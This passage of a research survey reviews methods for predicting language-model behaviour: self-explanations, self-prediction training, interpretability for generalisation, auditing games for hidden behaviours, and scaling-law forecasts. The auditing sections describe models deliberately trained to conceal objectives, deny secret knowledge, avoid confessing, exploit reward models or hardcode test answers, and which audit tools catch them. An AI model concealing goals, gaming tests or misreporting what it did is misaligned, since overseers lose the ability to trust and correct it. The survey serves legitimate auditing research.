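The simplest way to get an explanation is to ask the model. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models this way, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The models answered yes/no questions about short descriptions, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave, and explained each answer. Five other language models predicted each model's answer to a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. Most of the similar cases were real records that differed from the original in at most two details, which avoided the implausible combinations that artificial edits can create.

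Explanations made observers' predictions more accurate for every model. For GPT-5.2, the observers' average accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%. Mayne and colleagues report the *normalised simulatability gain*, the skill measure introduced earlier, with error measured as the share of wrong predictions. It ranged from 11% to 37%, so the best explanations removed over a third of the observers' mistakes.

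The benefit was smaller for stronger observers, as the next table shows.

| Observer | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Share of mistakes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

Gemini 3 Flash without explanations predicted about as well as Gemma with them, and better than Qwen or gpt-oss with them. This comparison is rough because the last two observers in the table made predictions for only about a sixth as many cases. It still suggests that using a better observer can improve predictions as much as adding an explanation.

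Part of the gain came from correcting observers' bias toward predicting a change. When the model's answer had stayed the same, observers wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without the explanation and in 12% to 20% with it. Persistence, or always predicting the same answer again, avoids this error. An observer who had been told that small edits often leave the answer unchanged might therefore have gained less from the explanations.

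Mayne and colleagues also ran the control described earlier, in which a different model explains the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. For other families, it fell by between 1.7 and 3.0 percentage points. The models' own explanations contained some extra information, but explanations from a model with no special access still provided roughly nine tenths of the gain.

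Some explanations were badly misleading. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue towards four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue and explained that it would avoid intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

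*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticizes tests of faithfulness for often relying on a single run, although a model can give different answers and explanations to the same input. This criticism applies to Mayne's main results, which use one answer per input. To measure the effect, Mayne and colleagues collected repeated answers from two of the models and calculated the largest possible gain for an observer who knew each model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, the limit was 77.8% and the measured gain was 35.6%, so randomness explains some of the shortfall, but less than half.

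To test self-explanations on CHIVE's claims, Karvonen and colleagues asked two Qwen models why they had behaved as they did and gave their answers to five observers, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8. The explanations did not help any observer predict the effects of edits. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the kind of task may explain the difference from Mayne's results, since Mayne's models sorted structured records, while CHIVE looks for strange behaviour in open-ended conversations. Self-explanations may therefore be most useful where the possible causes are few and already listed in the prompt.

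### Training for better explanations

Developers can train models to give explanations that are more useful for predicting their behavior. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model when its written reasoning lets an observer predict its answer to a changed question. When the reasoning fails this test, the model rewrites it, and the versions that pass become training examples.

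They tried this first with planted hints, such as a line stating that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The observer reads the reasoning and predicts what the model would have answered without the hint. The score is the *G-mean*, which combines how often the observer detects a hint that changed the answer with how often it correctly clears one that didn't:

G-mean = √(true positive rate × (1 − false positive rate))

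Training raised this score by 35 points. On one dataset of logic questions, the observer detected 12% of influential hints before training and 87% after, with fewer than 3% false alarms. After training, a model might write that it was changing its answer to agree with the user.

The second test replaced the hints with ordinary variations of a question, such as asking for the least instead of the most. Training improved the observer's accuracy by about 2 points. The two tests' results use different measures, so their ratio means little. Hase and Potts also compared the observer with one that saw only the model's original answer. On two of the datasets, reading the reasoning raised accuracy by 1.5 points before training; after training, it added 2.4 points on one and 3 on the other. On two other datasets, accuracy rose only because the model's answers had become more predictable.

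Even with hints, the improvement was narrow. Training worked for new hints in favour of an answer but barely for hints against one, where the G-mean rose from 53% to 57%. Hase and Potts also found no transfer between planted hints and ordinary variations. A planted hint gives the model one obvious thing to mention, so a high score on such a test is weak evidence that its explanations will be informative elsewhere.

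### Training models to predict themselves

Karvonen and colleagues had more success when they trained models to predict the effects of edits directly. They gave each model one of its own conversations followed by a CHIVE claim, which it had to answer yes or no. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. On conversations held back from training, both models improved greatly and came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. These included conversations from a different source, in which an automated auditor puts the model in difficult situations.

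The skill also carried over to planted hints, which the training had not included. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always answered that removing a user's opinion would change its verdict on a moral question. After training, it gave that answer in 82% of the cases where removing the opinion did change the verdict and 9% of those where it did not. It did less well with hints in multiple-choice questions, where the corresponding figures were 83% and 53%.

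On the full set of claims, including those the quality filters had removed, the trained models slightly outscored Opus, by 0.015 and 0.033 AUROC. Most of the advantage came from claims with vague mechanisms. The highest achievable score in CHIVE is unknown, but this result shows that at least some of the outcomes could be predicted better than Opus predicted them from the transcript.

Training the models to write explanations was less successful. For Qwen3-8B, the trained model's explanations helped weak observers but made strong ones less accurate, because the model confidently gave specific causes that were often wrong.

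A model that learns to predict itself might be using *privileged access*, meaning information about its internal state that no other model has. Or it might only have learned from thousands of examples how it tends to behave, which another model could learn too. Karvonen and colleagues tested these two explanations with a *cross-trained* control. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 examples of Qwen's behaviour, then did the same with examples of Llama's. In both cases, the other model predicted the target model as well as the target predicted itself. They found no evidence of privileged access, though they note that it might appear only with more training data.

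*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the opposite result. It describes training Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its behaviour in a separate "observer" role that shares the model's weights. On five tests, such as detecting when the model had given in to a user's opinion or claimed to have run code that it hadn't, the observer's mean AUROC was 0.907. Two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647.

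That gap is too large to dismiss, but lack of access to Qwen's internals may not fully explain it. A separate transcript monitor scored 0.828 with neither that access nor such training, so the cross-trained models may have scored low partly because they were weak monitors or because the training suited them badly. The observer's lead of 0.079 over the transcript monitor is a better guide to what the method adds in practice. That lead disappeared when both reasoned before stating a probability, with scores of 0.823 and 0.822.

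The two studies also differ in that most of the observer's tests concerned what the model had already done, while CHIVE's concerned what it would do if the prompt changed. A model could have privileged access to whether it has just lied without being able to predict which edit would have made it tell the truth.

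## Predicting generalisation and hidden behaviour from a model's internals

Tools that read activations did not help predict the naturally occurring behaviours in CHIVE. They have looked more useful for predicting how a model will handle inputs unlike its training data, and for finding a behaviour that someone has deliberately trained into a model and concealed. In both cases, the apparent benefit depends heavily on what information the competing predictor had and what it could do.

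### Which rule a model has learned

Several rules can fit the same training data, so two models with perfect scores on familiar inputs may behave differently on *out-of-distribution* inputs, which differ in kind from the training data. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's internals on familiar inputs can be used to predict which rule it will apply to out-of-distribution ones.

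They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to label strings of brackets as true or false. Under a *counting* rule, a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. A *nesting* rule also requires that no bracket closes before it has opened. Every training string satisfied both rules, like "(())", or neither, like "(()))", so a model could get a perfect training score with either rule. The test strings, such as "))((", had as many opening brackets as closing ones but in the wrong order, so a model would label them true if it followed the counting rule and false if it followed the nesting rule.

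The models had one to three layers and differed in number of attention heads, random seed and weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. All labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. On the test strings, some counted brackets, some followed the nesting rule at least approximately, and 18 of the one-layer models used only the first bracket.

An *attention head* is a part of a transformer that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. Li and colleagues examined each head's attention at the end of familiar strings. They called a head *hierarchical* if its attention distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened from all other positions in at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds. They predicted that a model with such a head would follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three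 layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head labelled most test strings in line with the nesting rule, but 32% of the models that behaved this way had no such head.

The baseline used only the training settings (depth, number of heads and weight decay). Li and colleagues compared it with the head rule and with a classifier based on general attention statistics, such as the largest weight. The table gives AUROCs for predicting whether a model belonged to the nesting group.

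| Predictor | New models, settings already seen | New models, new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Hierarchical-head rule | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

For the middle column, the researchers split the models at random, and the settings predicted better than the internals. One-layer models never learned the nesting rule, so the number of layers was enough to predict the outcome for a third of the models. For the right-hand column, the researchers held out all 30 models that shared one combination of depth and weight decay. The settings then predicted little better than chance, while the internals kept much of their accuracy. The random split favoured the baseline because its predictions could draw on the outcomes of similar models, although random splits often favour the more complex method.

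The gain of about 0.2 on new settings is real evidence that the internals help predict behaviour, but it is an average over only six combinations, because the models in the other three didn't include both kinds. The test was also held-out rather than prospective, because Li and colleagues identified the head types in the same population of models.

In a second task, Li and colleagues used 79 larger transformers that turned English statements into questions. The settings could not serve as a baseline because the models differed essentially only in their random seeds. A model could learn to front either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb, and the two rules agreed on all the training sentences. Attention to the main clause's verb predicted which rule a model would follow, with an AUROC of 0.76. The base rate is a stronger baseline here. The reported precision and recall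 imply that the attention-based prediction is right for about 72% of the models, while predicting the main-clause rule for every model would be right for about 67%.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the heads caused the behaviour they predicted. In the bracket models, they made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Models with one type of hierarchical head then followed the nesting rule less, but models with the other type followed it more, so the second type had been reducing rule-following even though its presence predicted it. A feature can therefore predict behaviour without producing it. But such a feature could be absent from models that are trained differently and still follow the rule, so researchers need to retest the prediction whenever the training changes.

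### Ten labelled examples as the baseline

Li and colleagues gave the predictors no information about how a model handled the unfamiliar strings. In practice, someone who could write a few such strings could run the model on them and often infer its rule from the answers, because most models fell into distinct groups. Internals are more clearly useful when nobody knows in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

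*Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples* (Singhal, Forristal and colleagues, 2022) had earlier measured how strong this baseline is. The task was to predict which of two models would do better on a new dataset, given ten labelled examples from it. Both models did about equally well on familiar data. The baseline was to pick the model that got more of the ten examples right.

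The competing method used *feature attributions*, which estimate how much each word of the input influenced the model's answer. In one dataset, the task is to judge whether one sentence implies another, and the examples are designed to catch models that answer yes whenever the second sentence appears word for word inside the first. Such a model would wrongly answer that "the doctor near the lawyer slept" implies "the lawyer slept". Singhal and colleagues calculated how much the shared words influenced each model's answer and predicted that the model relying on them more would do worse. The table shows how often each method correctly ranked a pair of models that differed mainly in how much of the new data they were trained on.

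| Dataset | Accuracy on ten examples | Best attribution score |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases with swapped words | 88.7% | 91.4% |
| Implication, shared sequence of words | 90.6% | 91.3% |
| Implication, shared clause | 81.6% | 87.1% |

The best scores were those the researchers had designed for the known flaw in each dataset. Scores that did not target the flaw were right only 50% to 75% of the time. Even knowing the flaw wasn't always enough, since a second score designed for the swapped words reached only 76.2%, well below the baseline. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that someone with only ten examples couldn't be sure which score to use. The attributions therefore added one to six points for a user who already knew the models' flaw and had picked the right score for it.

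### Whether a particular answer is correct

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predicted which answers from a single model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would be wrong, whereas the two studies above compare models with one another. The usual baseline for this task is the model's *confidence*, the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer.

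Their most successful method, *counterfactual simulation*, starts from an algorithm that earlier research found inside the model. In one task, the prompt mentions two people, repeats one of the names and asks for the other. The model solves this by representing whether the answer is the first name or the second. The method then has three steps:

1. *Locate.* Using prompts that the model answers correctly, the researchers find the part of the activations that carries this position. They do this by copying candidate parts from one prompt's run into another's and checking that the answer changes as the algorithm implies.
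2. *Transplant.* They copy the same part from a new prompt's run into runs on several known prompts with different names.
3. *Score.* They measure how reliably the known prompts now produce the name in the transplanted position. If they rarely do, the model probably did not use its normal method on the new prompt, and its answer is more likely to be wrong.

Huang and colleagues tested five tasks, each with two changes that should not affect the right answer, such as typos or names in another language. Counterfactual simulation was the best predictor in eight of the ten altered settings, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than the baselines'. Ordinary probes often failed to generalise to the altered prompts. On questions about whether a price falls within a range, the score of a probe at the end of the prompt fell from 0.955 on familiar prompts to 0.627 when the currency symbol changed,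 while the simulation's score fell from 0.907 to 0.856.

Another experiment shows when confidence stops working. The model had to name a city's country after seeing two example cities from one other country. The next table compares the simulation with confidence in the first few tokens, at the temperature setting where confidence performed better.

| Country of both examples | Model's accuracy | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, simulation |
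|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| India | 85% | 0.911 | 0.928 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

The simulation gained nothing with Vietnamese examples but gained 0.19 with Surinamese ones, which lowered the model's accuracy by 18 points from its usual 90%. Huang and colleagues chose changes that caused a notable drop in accuracy, so their average gain describes conditions that are bad for confidence scores. The gain would be smaller for inputs that had shifted less. The researchers also acknowledge that their methods don't outperform confidence on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, probably because its questions share little except their format. On familiar MMLU questions, confidence scored 0.810 and the simulation 0.785.

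Checking the answer directly would have been a stronger baseline than confidence on the simpler tasks. The simulation needs the model's answer and an algorithm for the task, and anyone who has both can often check the answer with a few lines of code, such as code that finds the name that occurs only once or tests whether a price lies in a range. The results on these tasks are good evidence that the internals carry information about errors, but the method would be useful mainly where nobody can compute the right answer. The comparison there should include a strong language model that reads the question and the answer and judges whether the answer is correct.

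Huang and colleagues conclude that features that causally contribute to an answer are the most reliable predictors. Their features had to show whether a single network was using its normal method on a particular input. Li's heads worked against the rule they predicted, which seems to conflict with Huang's conclusion, but they served to distinguish one trained network from another, and a side effect of training can do that.

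### How an auditing game works

Unlike real audits, auditing games have a known right answer, because the organisers trained the hidden behaviour into the model. Investigators must not know the behaviour beforehand, because anyone who does can find a feature or an activation that seems to show it. Investigators with *black-box* access can only send inputs and read outputs, while those with *white-box* access can also read or change activations.

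In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a game in which human teams looked for a model's hidden objective. They had trained the model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and then to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The successful teams' tools included sparse autoencoders and several other techniques. The result shows that people can find a concealed objective, but four teams and one model are too few to show how much each tool contributed. The same people couldn't repeat the game because they knew the answer, so later researchers replaced the human teams with language-model agents.

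Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared black-box and white-box techniques more directly. They trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model, for example, replied as though it knew the user was a woman but denied knowing this when asked. Another language model then tried to guess the secret using each technique. The best techniques in all three settings used *prefilling*, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue, which requires no access to activations. The secret-word test for activation oracles used another of these families, so naming the word from activations is impressive only if it works better than a well-designed prefill.

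### Fifty-six models with known secrets

AuditBench is a larger set of auditing games. Sheshadri and colleagues gave a Llama model with 70 billion parameters one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They produced four versions for each behaviour by combining two ways of instilling it with two ways of preventing confessions:

- *Instilling the behaviour.* Some models trained on chat transcripts that demonstrated it, and others on 40,000 synthetic documents that described a fictional model with it.
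- *Preventing confessions.* Some models learned from examples of replies that gave nothing away. Others also learned from examples of confessions, labelled as bad replies.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and usually had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if another model judged that any of the guesses matched. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

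| Investigator's equipment | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and automated sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The top three tools are all black-box. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format, and in user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own. "Automated" means a helper model generated many varied inputs and returned all the results. Without the helper model, the same three techniques scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than chat alone. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it.

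White-box tools therefore look good or bad depending on the baseline, even within a single benchmark. On document-trained models with the weaker protection against confessions, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. Automated text completion achieved 86.6%. On transcript-trained models with the same protection, white-box tools changed the success rate by less than one percentage point. On models trained on labelled confessions, they reduced it by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

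The most favourable example concerned a model that was sceptical of laws regulating AI. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAE features, which pointed it towards AI policy. It succeeded in 15 runs with automated prefilling, 15 with text completion and 14 with activation oracles. This was one of the 12 models that Sheshadri and colleagues used to develop their tools, so the tools may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

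A useful tool can score poorly if the agent investigating the model doesn't make good use of its evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected answers to tests. SAE features correctly pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues found similar failures with black-box evidence. They suggest that more capable agents may make better use of what the tools reveal, so these scores are not an upper limit on how well the tools can perform.

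### Traces of the training method

The success of text completion on document-trained models may be due more to their training than to the tool. A model trained on documents about its behaviour can be expected to produce similar text when it continues a document. Automated text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the transcript-trained ones.

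The training method can also help white-box tools. Most test models are made by *narrow fine-tuning*, a short extra round of training focused on one behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), by Minder and colleagues, compares a model's activations before and after such training. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, an agent given this comparison identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than agents that relied on prompting. Steering the model with an amplified version of the average difference in activations often made it reveal its behaviour.

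Two things make this less encouraging for real audits. The comparison needs a copy of the model from just before it acquired the behaviour, which may not exist if a flaw developed gradually during ordinary training. The traces also weakened when Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated data into the fine-tuning, so a tool that depends on them may be detecting recent training on a single subject. Test models have had such training, but a model with a naturally occurring flaw may not have.

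In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. (A *model organism* is a model with a deliberately implanted behaviour.) They trained 61 models of about a billion parameters to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in any military context. They used seven training methods for each quirk. The most realistic method included the relevant examples in the model's original preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. They made another 96 models by training "students" of one architecture on replies from "teachers" of another.

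A model that shows its quirk more often is easier to catch, so the researchers adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often when a prompt called for it. In nearly all cases, the rate was within 6 percentage points of the rate for the most realistic training method. They also excluded models whose ordinary replies revealed the quirk to a reader who didn't know what to look for.

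Even after this matching, the results of activation oracles, steering and two other white-box methods varied greatly with how the models were trained. No training method consistently produced the easiest models to interpret, but the realistic one often produced some of the hardest. The students were generally much harder to interpret than the other models, although they showed their quirks about as often as their teachers did. An interpretability method that did well on one set of test models could therefore have done poorly if the organisers had trained the same behaviour differently.

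The black-box check in this study was weak because the reader saw replies to prompts unrelated to the quirk and could not question the model, for instance by asking for ten dinner suggestions. The study is therefore better evidence about how fragile white-box results are than about whether white-box tools beat a determined questioner. Its models were also tiny by current standards, and the tools might work differently on larger ones.

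Test models can be unrealistically hard to audit as well as unrealistically easy. Training a model specifically not to confess may hide a behaviour better than ordinary training would. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which of their training methods produces models most like those auditors will face, so they recommend testing tools on many kinds of model.

### Separating a general gain from an artefact

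If a tool only detects traces of narrow training, its advantage should shrink as those traces fade. Organisers could test this by instilling each behaviour in several ways, including as a small part of a long and varied training run, while keeping the behaviour equally strong. They would fix the tool's settings using some of the training methods and score it only on others that its developers never saw. On those, the tool should still beat an investigator who has the same budget and the best automated black-box techniques. Another investigator should make ten guesses without any access to the model, because many people would guess flattery and self-promotion without examining it.

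*Decoy* models would provide a further check. To test whether a tool can detect a secret loyalty to Russia, the organisers could train one model to have the loyalty and a decoy on an equal amount of balanced material about Russian foreign policy. Investigators would not know which model was which, and would have to predict each one's answers to specific new questions, such as whether it would recommend lifting a particular sanction. A tool that detects only the subject of the training would flag both models equally, so it would not help investigators predict which one would favour Russia.

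## Scaling laws against small-model rankings and curve extension

Interpretability tools only work on a model that exists. A developer predicting how a large model will perform before its training finishes has to rely on smaller models or, once training has started, on the early part of the run.

### From compute to loss to accuracy

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual calculations that training requires. A common scaling law for loss is a power law plus a constant:

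L(C) = A / C^α + E

Here C is the compute, and E is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. A and α determine how large the rest of the loss is and how quickly it shrinks as C grows. Researchers fit E, A and α to the results of several small models.

Forecasting a benchmark score takes a second step. The first step now predicts the *task loss*, the model's error at predicting the correct answers to the benchmark's questions, and an S-shaped curve converts this into accuracy:

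Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here b is the accuracy from guessing, and a + b is the highest possible accuracy. L₀ is the loss at the midpoint of the curve, and k is the curve's steepness, which is negative because accuracy rises as loss falls.

In an invented example, three small models use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and reach task losses of 1.50, 1.20 and 0.99. The first tenfold increase in compute reduced the loss by 0.30 and the second by 0.21, 70% as much. The power law continues this pattern, so the next two tenfold increases should reduce the loss by 0.147 and 0.103, which gives 0.74 at 10,000 units. If a = 0.70, b = 0.25, k = −10 and L₀ = 0.9, the model at 100 units scores 45% and the predicted score at 10,000 units is 83%. Small errors in the predicted loss matter, because a loss of 0.79 instead of 0.74 would lower the predicted score by nearly 6 points. Three final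 scores can't determine the four constants of the second curve, so researchers add results from checkpoints saved during training.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two well-known early forecasts. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It says it made this prediction shortly after the training run began, without using partial results. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on most of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and registered that prediction before training finished. Both forecasts were therefore prospective, but outsiders saw them only alongside the results and could not check what else OpenAI had predicted. OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of the coding forecast, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and plotted only one group. It did not compare either forecast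 with a simpler rule.

### Choosing training data with one small model

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested whether scaling laws help developers choose training data better than the simple baseline of ranking corpora (collections of training text) by one small experiment. They used 25 corpora, including well-known web collections and variants of these with different filtering or mixtures. On each corpus they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds per size, for a total of 1,050 models. They trained each model on 100 tokens per parameter.

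The task was to predict which corpora would produce the best 1-billion-parameter models, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. *Decision accuracy* is the share of the 300 possible pairs of corpora for which a method picks the better one.

Ranking the corpora by the accuracy of 150-million-parameter models trained on them gave the correct choice about 80% of the time. Training these models takes only about 2% of the compute needed for the large ones, because smaller models are also trained on less text.

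The scaling-law method fits the two-step law to several model sizes for each corpus, then picks the corpus with the higher predicted accuracy. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight variants. Some fixed the lowest and highest accuracy in advance, which left fewer constants to fit, and another predicted accuracy directly from compute. The researchers also varied which model sizes they used for the fit. No variant chose better than ranking at a single size with the same compute, although the best ones matched it. One disadvantage of the scaling-law method is that it must divide its compute among at least three sizes, while ranking can use it all on one larger model.

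This was a held-out test with a baseline simpler than a scaling law, but it wasn't prospective, because the researchers already had the large models' results when they compared the methods. A perfect score may be impossible. For some corpora, large models that differed only in their random seed had accuracies with a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most benchmarks, so luck partly determines which of two similar corpora counts as better.

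How well small models predicted the ranking also depended on the benchmark. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, small models gave useful rankings with a hundred-thousandth of the compute used for the large models. On BoolQ, which has yes/no questions about short passages, only unfinished runs of the large models predicted the ranking noticeably better than guessing.

### When scaling curves cross

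Ranking two corpora at one model size gives the wrong order at the target size if their scaling curves cross between the two sizes. The next table adds a second corpus to the invented example.

| Compute | Loss with corpus A | Loss with corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.500 | 1.360 |
| 10 | 1.200 | 1.120 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.952 |
| 10,000 | 0.740 | 0.752 |

Corpus B is better at all three small sizes, so a ranking at any of those sizes would put it first, but Corpus A is better at 10,000 units. A scaling law fitted to the three small results for each corpus would predict this reversal, because B's lead shrinks in a regular way.

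The prediction is sensitive to noise, though. If noise raised A's loss at 100 units from 0.99 to 1.00, the law would predict a loss of 0.778 for A at 10,000 units, and B would rank ahead of A instead. A scaling law can therefore predict crossings that a ranking cannot, but it also magnifies noise in the small models' results, and the two effects may cancel out.

Magnusson and colleagues infer from the ranking's high accuracy that relatively few crossings affected the choices. They also report that the measured curves often crossed and that real crossings were hard to distinguish from noise. A better scaling law could still beat the ranking on the same data.

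### How often a scaling law fits a task

Predicting accuracy from loss works only if the two have a stable relationship. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked for one in 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. They used the form:

y = a·exp(c·x) + b

Here y is performance on the task and x measures the model's error on a separate body of text. The paper calls this linear scaling because a plot of y against exp(c·x) is a straight line. The line fitted closely for 18 of the 46 tasks (39%). On the others, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or had no clear trend.

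Ordinary research choices could also change the result. Lourie and colleagues used a conversational question-answering task to compare models trained on two web corpora. Which corpus seemed better depended on whether they measured loss on web text or computer code. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, performance changed direction with scale in Gadre's data but followed a clean trend in DataDecide's.

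The 39% figure measures how well the curves fit data already seen. Lourie and colleagues did not forecast new models or compare the laws with a simple rule, which might also do badly on the noisy tasks. Some irregular results may come from testing too narrow a range of models. For example, DataDecide's models showed no trend on BoolQ, but Gadre's models, whose losses varied more, did.

### Getting more information from small models

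Small models often score near chance on hard benchmarks, so their scores are of little use for rankings or scaling laws. One remedy is to record the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, even when a wrong answer gets a higher probability. Magnusson and colleagues found that this raised decision accuracy on two programming benchmarks from roughly chance to about 80%, but did not help predict accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks.

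Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, instead measure how well a model follows a worked solution written by an expert or a stronger model. One measure, for example, is whether each token in the solution is among the model's five most likely continuations. They combine ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 *proxy metrics*.

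Choosing between DataDecide's corpora with the best proxy metric gave the right answer more than 85% of the time, using models that needed about a hundred-thousandth of the target compute. Ranking by benchmark accuracy needed more than a tenth of the target compute to do as well. This was a held-out test against a simpler rule, but the researchers picked the best of 80 metrics after seeing how they all performed, so the metric would probably do worse on new corpora. The method still ranks corpora by one small experiment, so the improvement came from a better measurement rather than from extrapolating a curve.

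In another test, Patel and colleagues ranked 18 existing models on reasoning benchmarks. They trained a predictor on scores from four benchmarks and tested it on two others. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true ones, compared with 0.36 for rankings based on loss. However, the loss baseline could not use the scores from the four benchmarks. A fairer simple baseline would rank the models by their average score on those four, at least where those scores are known.

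In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) make the benchmark easier instead of changing what they measure. They give small models help with each problem, such as the beginning of a worked solution. They then fit a single law to accuracy at many combinations of compute and help, and use it to predict a larger model's accuracy without help.

In the clearest example, a model trained with 10²³ FLOPs scored 25.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A scaling law that used hints, fitted to models with at most a thousandth of that compute, predicted the score to within 3 points, although these models scored near zero without hints. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models missed by 13 points. Across several families of models and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

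The test held out the larger models and used an ordinary scaling law as the baseline. The main results exclude families in which every model scored above zero without help. In those families, an ordinary law has more usable data to fit, and hints may add less. The method also needs correct solutions or a stronger model to provide the help, so it would be hard to use on problems that nobody can solve yet.

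### Forecasting the rest of a run

After training begins, a forecaster can also use the early part of the run. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, used DataDecide's published runs to train a small network, NeuNeu, that predicts a model's later benchmark accuracies. Its inputs are the model's accuracies from the first 20% of training and the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens of ordinary text.

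The main baseline was a logistic scaling law, the S-shaped curve from the two-step method. Hu and colleagues fitted it separately for each task and gave it the model's true future loss, which a real forecaster would not have. NeuNeu still did better, with a mean absolute error of 1.99 percentage points across 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for the scaling law. The test runs used new random seeds, a corpus withheld from NeuNeu's training, or different model families, including some models much larger than any NeuNeu had trained on. NeuNeu also did better on 13 tasks left out of its training than scaling laws fitted to those tasks.

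The logistic law had the advantage of being given the future loss, but it was not given the run's early accuracies. The next table averages the published errors on ten standard benchmarks to show how much this matters. LC-PFN is a network trained on artificial examples to extend learning curves.

| Predictor | Sees the run's early accuracies | Mean error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy in the training data | No | 5.5 |
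| Logistic scaling law with true future loss | No | 3.6 |
| LC-PFN | Yes | 3.1 |
| NeuNeu using accuracies only | Yes | 2.1 |
| Full NeuNeu | Yes | 1.8 |

Hu and colleagues estimate that NeuNeu, when given only accuracies, keeps about 90% of its reduction in error over the logistic law across all tasks. Learning from real training runs probably helped too, since LC-PFN's result shows that early accuracies alone are not enough.

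The main comparison omits persistence, the obvious simple baseline that uses the same information. NeuNeu also picked which of two runs would finish with higher accuracy 76.6% of the time, against 63.7% for the logistic law, but the relevant simple rule would be to pick whichever run was already ahead. These held-out results are good evidence that NeuNeu improves on a common scaling law, but they don't show how much of that gain a trivial rule could match.

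Patel and colleagues' evidence on training runs has the same gap. They used results from the first 80,000 steps of training a 7-billion-parameter model to predict its accuracy on ten benchmarks at the held-out final checkpoint, step 1.4 million. Proxy metrics had an average error of 2.4 points. The two baselines, scaling laws based on loss and compute, had average errors of 5.9 and 5.5 points. Proxy metrics had the lowest error on only five of the ten benchmarks, and all the results came from a single training run.

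### Language models as forecasters of training

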